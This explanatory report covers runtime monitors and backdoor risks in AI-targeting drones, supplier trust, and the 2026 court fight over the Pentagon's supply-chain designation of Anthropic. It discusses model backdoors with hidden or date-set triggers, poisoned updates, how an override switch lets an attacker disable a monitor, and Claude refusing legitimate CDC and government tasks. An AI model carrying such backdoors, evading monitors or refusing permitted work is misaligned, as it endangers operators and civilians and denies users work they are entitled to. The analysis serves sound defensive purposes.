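A strict monitor also keeps the drone out of part of its area. If the area measures 2 kilometres by 1 and the monitor keeps the drone 64 metres from every edge, the drone loses about 18% of it. The loss is smaller if the monitor sets the margin from the drone's actual speed, because at 5 metres per second the drone needs a margin of only about 14 metres. The drone may still be unable to reach a tank just inside the boundary.

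The monitor is likely to block more legitimate attacks than unapproved ones. Suppose it blocks one legitimate attack in 200, and the software tries to fire without approval once in 10,000 attacks. Over 10,000 attacks, the monitor would stop about 50 legitimate ones and one unapproved one. That may be worthwhile, but soldiers who see only the 50 will want an override switch, and an attacker who can reach that switch can turn the monitor off.

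The F-16 system's designers faced the same problem. They ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing crashes third, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

Pulling up is nearly always safe for an aircraft about to hit the ground, but weapons often have no such safe action. If the example drone lands when its monitor finds a fault, the enemy may capture it, and if it flies home, the enemy may follow it to its operators. Refusing to fire is usually the cautious choice for a drone hunting tanks, but if an air-defence system refuses to fire at an approaching missile, the people it protects may die.

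### No specification for a lawful target

A monitor can enforce "stay inside this area" because engineers can write the rule in coordinates, but nobody has written a usable specification for "fire only at lawful targets". The law of war forbids attacking soldiers who are surrendering, and an ambulance can lose its protection if its crew uses it to harm the enemy. Even an attack on a tank is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These judgements depend on intentions and circumstances that a camera may not show.

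Even "this picture shows a tank" has no exact definition in terms of an image's pixel values. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), formal specifications are hard to write for ordinary software too, which is one reason few engineers use them.

Researchers can prove some things about learned models. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford verified small neural networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. The networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, so the researchers could state rules like "if an aircraft is close and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn". Such rules are harder to state for a camera picture, because it has a million or more numbers and none of them has such a meaning by itself.

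For image models, engineers can try to prove that small changes to a particular picture never change the answer. If the model labels a picture "tank", they might prove that it still does so when every pixel becomes up to 1% lighter or darker. This gives some protection against subtle deception, but only for pictures close to the ones they checked. A painted marker changes a few pixels by much more than 1%, so the proof would not rule out a backdoor with that trigger. DARPA's CLARA programme, which began in 2026, funds research into combining learned models with logical reasoning that people can verify (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). It concerns new AI components, not models already in weapons.

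In the meantime, engineers can specify parts of the rule. A monitor could block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital, or more than one strike per approval. These limits would stop some unlawful attacks regardless of the model's output, but they depend on accurate data. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to the US government, whose account China rejected, planners had misidentified the building, and the databases they used to check targets did not have the embassy's current location. A monitor that relied on those databases would have allowed the strike.

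## Deciding which suppliers to trust

Tests cannot rule out every backdoor in the example drone's model, and a monitor can prevent only some of the harm a bad model might do. The army therefore also has to judge the manufacturer by who owns it, where its engineers work, which governments can give it orders and how it has behaved before. These facts cannot prove that a particular file is clean, but they affect how the army should interpret its test results. For example, the army should give more weight to a backdoor detector's alarm if it already has intelligence that casts suspicion on the supplier.

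An army can wrongly trust a supplier or wrongly exclude one. Crypto AG's customers trusted a respected company in a neutral country and received rigged machines. An army that excludes an honest company can't use that company's product and may have to settle for a worse one.

### Ownership, location and maintainers

Ownership matters mainly because governments can compel companies on their territory to help them. In 2017 the US government told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, arguing that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services. Antivirus software is a sensitive purchase because it reads nearly every file on a computer and updates itself frequently. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy, and officials published no example of a sabotaged product.

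The Commerce Department banned US sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That September, many American customers found that the program had removed itself and installed another company's antivirus software. Kaspersky had arranged the switch to keep its customers protected, but a hostile supplier could use automatic updates to replace its product just as easily.

An American company may also employ engineers abroad. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to recognise a harmful one. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. No public evidence shows that any of the engineers tampered with the systems.

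Open-source code may have no company behind it to vet. In August 2025 the security company Hunted Labs reported that more than 30 Pentagon software packages used fast-glob, a small file-finding tool maintained by a single developer in Russia. Hunted Labs found no malicious code, and the developer said nobody had ever asked for hidden changes. An army can handle such code by reviewing one version, keeping its own copy and refusing automatic updates. Checking maintainers' nationality would not have helped with XZ Utils, because nobody knows who "Jia Tan" was.

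### Two laws for excluding a supplier

The Pentagon has two legal powers to exclude a supplier it considers a supply-chain risk. Congress created one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in the defence act for 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), lawmakers feared that suppliers would introduce counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions of the risk differ in a few words that later decided two court cases:

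| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the power covers | National security systems, including weapons | Information-technology products that agencies buy |

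Both definitions concern what someone might do, so the Pentagon can exclude a supplier without proving that tampering took place. Both laws require the defense secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under Section 3252, the secretary must tell Congress which measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not work.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

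The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 it used a special version, Claude Gov. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under both laws on 3 March 2026. The department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

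The risk assessment was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could get worse as the company added new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's terms and its "increasingly hostile" statements to the press.

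Two incidents added to the Pentagon's concern. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a restriction at a December 2025 meeting, but only if the Pentagon called the company for permission in real time. If his account is right, the Pentagon has a serious practical objection, because a commander under fire may not have time to call a supplier.

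### What Anthropic could change

Anthropic answered the technical claims with declarations from two senior employees, and the government offered no evidence against them. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised their account, a new version of Claude reached the Pentagon in four steps:

1. Anthropic trained the model and gave it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors.
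2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its answers with set baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.
3. Once the Pentagon approved the model and put it into service, its weights stayed fixed. Anthropic could not reach it, alter it, shut it down or see what users typed.
4. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a new model, which went through the same tests before it replaced the old one.

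Claude Gov also had a safeguard that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything.

These facts describe how the Pentagon installed Claude, and they would not hold for a model that runs on its maker's own servers. Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour, because they may contain a backdoor that activates on a set date. The declarations therefore answer the claims about gradual decline and interference during an operation, but they do not rule out a backdoor present at delivery.

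The government changed its argument accordingly. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, Michael's second declaration discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

That is technically possible. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the government had offered no evidence that existing tests would miss such a change. There is more reason to doubt that tests would catch hidden triggers, but any supplier's model could contain one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The government's case therefore depended on whether Anthropic was more likely than other companies to poison a model.

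### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful. Lin read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks" by an adversary, not at a company that openly insists on its contract terms. Lin saw no reason to think that a supplier who argued in public would turn to secret sabotage. The Pentagon could also have used ordinary purchasing rules to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier.

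The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

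The government argued that predicting supply-chain risk is the Pentagon's speciality and that judges should defer to it. It denied that it had acted because of Anthropic's speech and said the dispute was about a contract. It also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. This concern is reasonable, because the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and still receive it inside another company's product. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies.

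Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers. Some federal agencies won their part of the case because they had taken no final action against the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic separately challenged the Section 4713 designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war. On 25 September, the same judges upheld the exclusion two to one.

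Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focused on the word "manipulate". In their view, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", RedState reports, but the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, not why, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

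The majority's reasoning about future versions matters most for software integrity. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

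Katsas also pointed out that Claude had already refused some government tasks. Some of these refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin's order describes how Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. It reasoned that checking every Pentagon system that used Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose a "clean break". It also accepted that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections only afterwards. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Its reason was that the Pentagon had never punished the company during years of public advocacy on AI safety.

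Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts because it comes at the end of a list that begins with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". The majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a security risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. Courthouse News reports that Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

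The wording partly supports both readings. The list includes "extract data" without mentioning motive, which fits the majority's reading. But if every deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, the word "maliciously" earlier in the list is redundant, which favours Henderson's reading.

The two courts applied different laws, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive under the narrower one. But they also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, which the different statutory wording does not explain. Lin found that he acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he acted because of the contract dispute.

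The National Law Review warns that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary commercial practices. A software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying might count as a risk, and so might any developer that can send updates. The judges did not rule on such cases, but the second would include the example drone's manufacturer.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling applies nationwide because Congress gave this court alone the power to review such designations (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing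 Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

### Sabotage, restrictions and dependence

The dispute mixes up secret sabotage, openly stated restrictions and dependence on one supplier. Each calls for different evidence and a different response.

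If the example drone's manufacturer secretly trains the model to ignore one country's tanks, it compromises the drone's integrity. To judge this risk, the army needs evidence about who could plant such a change and who would want to. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged Claude or planned to. The Pentagon had searched its Anthropic software for malicious changes, and the government did not claim to have found any.

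Now suppose the manufacturer announces that its model will mark vehicles but never people. An army that buys the drone on those terms gets the model it approved, so the model's integrity is intact. An army that needs a model that marks people can buy a different drone. But a restriction can block more than its maker intended. A model trained not to mark people might miss a tank with soldiers sitting on it, just as Claude refused legitimate work at the disease-control agency.

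The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic could build in restrictions that the department could not monitor, according to Courthouse News. An open restriction could become secret sabotage if it were hidden in this way. Lin described Anthropic's usage policy as a contractual limit that the company had no technical means of enforcing, while the majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic could enforce its limits through training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company cannot stop a delivered model with fixed weights from doing a task but can train the next one to refuse. To establish a risk of sabotage, someone would have to show that the company was likely to do this without telling its customer.

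Depending on a supplier is a problem even when nobody doubts its honesty. The company may go bankrupt, change its terms or stop work on its government's orders, as happened with the updates for Ukraine's F-16 jammers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Lawfare also acknowledges that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised real questions about the supplier's reliability, but it treats the designation as a separate matter.

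These are good reasons to have a substitute ready, but they do not by themselves justify calling a supplier a security threat. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said that a government that did not trust Claude could simply stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer answered that the company might add "new red lines" and that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Even an urgent change of supplier seems to take months, since the period allowed for removing Claude was 180 days.

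### Alternatives to exclusion

An army has several ways to reduce these risks without excluding a supplier:

| Measure | Secret sabotage | Stated restrictions | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if their models check each other | Helps if another supplier accepts the work | Helps most |
| Government-held weights | Prevents remote changes after delivery | Little effect | Keeps the current version available |
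| Testing each version | Catches some changes | Reveals many refusals | Shows whether a substitute works |
| Insider vetting | Makes sabotage harder | No effect | No effect |
| Contract terms | Little effect | Settles them in advance | Gives time to switch |

If two suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of cutting off the army in a given year, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if each has a 1% chance of delivering a sabotaged model, using both raises the chance of receiving at least one from 1% to about 2%. The army can offset this by running both models on every camera picture and showing the operator anything that either one marks as a tank, so that a backdoor in just one model could not hide a tank. The operator would see more false alarms, and the check would fail if both suppliers had started from the same poisoned public model.

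If an army holds a model's weights on its own machines, the supplier cannot replace or withdraw the model remotely. The army can check the file's hash every day to detect changes and, if the contract allows, keep using the model after a dispute with the supplier. But it has to pay for the computers and staff to run the model and protect the weights from theft. The model will also fall behind newer ones if the supplier sends no replacement.

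Testing each version works best when the army keeps the old model in service until the new one passes. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it did not have to accept one before it had finished testing. Testing is good at finding unwanted refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in 200, a test of 1,000 realistic requests has more than a 99% chance of revealing at least one refusal. Testing is much less reliable at finding hidden triggers.

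Vetting covers the people who might plant a backdoor. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March 2026. Investigators who grant a clearance have found no disqualifying ties, but they still don't know what is in the weights. Clearances also tend to favour senior staff, whom Banerjee and Aarne consider well placed to evade controls. Manufacturers can add protection by requiring two people to approve every change to the training data or the final model.

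Contract terms are the most direct way to deal with open restrictions. The army could require the manufacturer to list every type of task it has trained the model to refuse, give a year's notice before withdrawing the model, and let the army keep using the last approved version. A contract will not deter a saboteur, and suing afterwards does not undo a failed mission. Negotiating these terms early also matters. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in military AI and then undermined it by using threats and punishment in its dispute with Anthropic.

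Excluding a supplier makes the most sense when a hostile government can give it orders and the buyer cannot limit what the product does. Exclusion also burdens other companies. The National Law Review notes that contractors are barred from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract, but it is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting program that contains Claude. Some contractors may remove Claude everywhere to be safe.

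### Recent and pending legislation

The defence act of December 2025 addressed some of these risks by excluding suppliers and staff according to nationality or location. It barred people based in China and certain other countries from working on the Pentagon's cloud systems, and told the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, a contractor could adapt one and sell the result under another name. To enforce the DeepSeek rule, the Pentagon therefore also needs reliable records of which earlier models a product came from.

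A pending Senate bill would set incident-reporting rules for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Reports could warn other users of the same model before they suffered the same failure, but only if the supplier noticed the failure and recognised it as an incident. Congress could also settle the main legal question in the Anthropic case by stating whether "manipulate" in Section 4713 includes restrictions that a supplier has openly disclosed.
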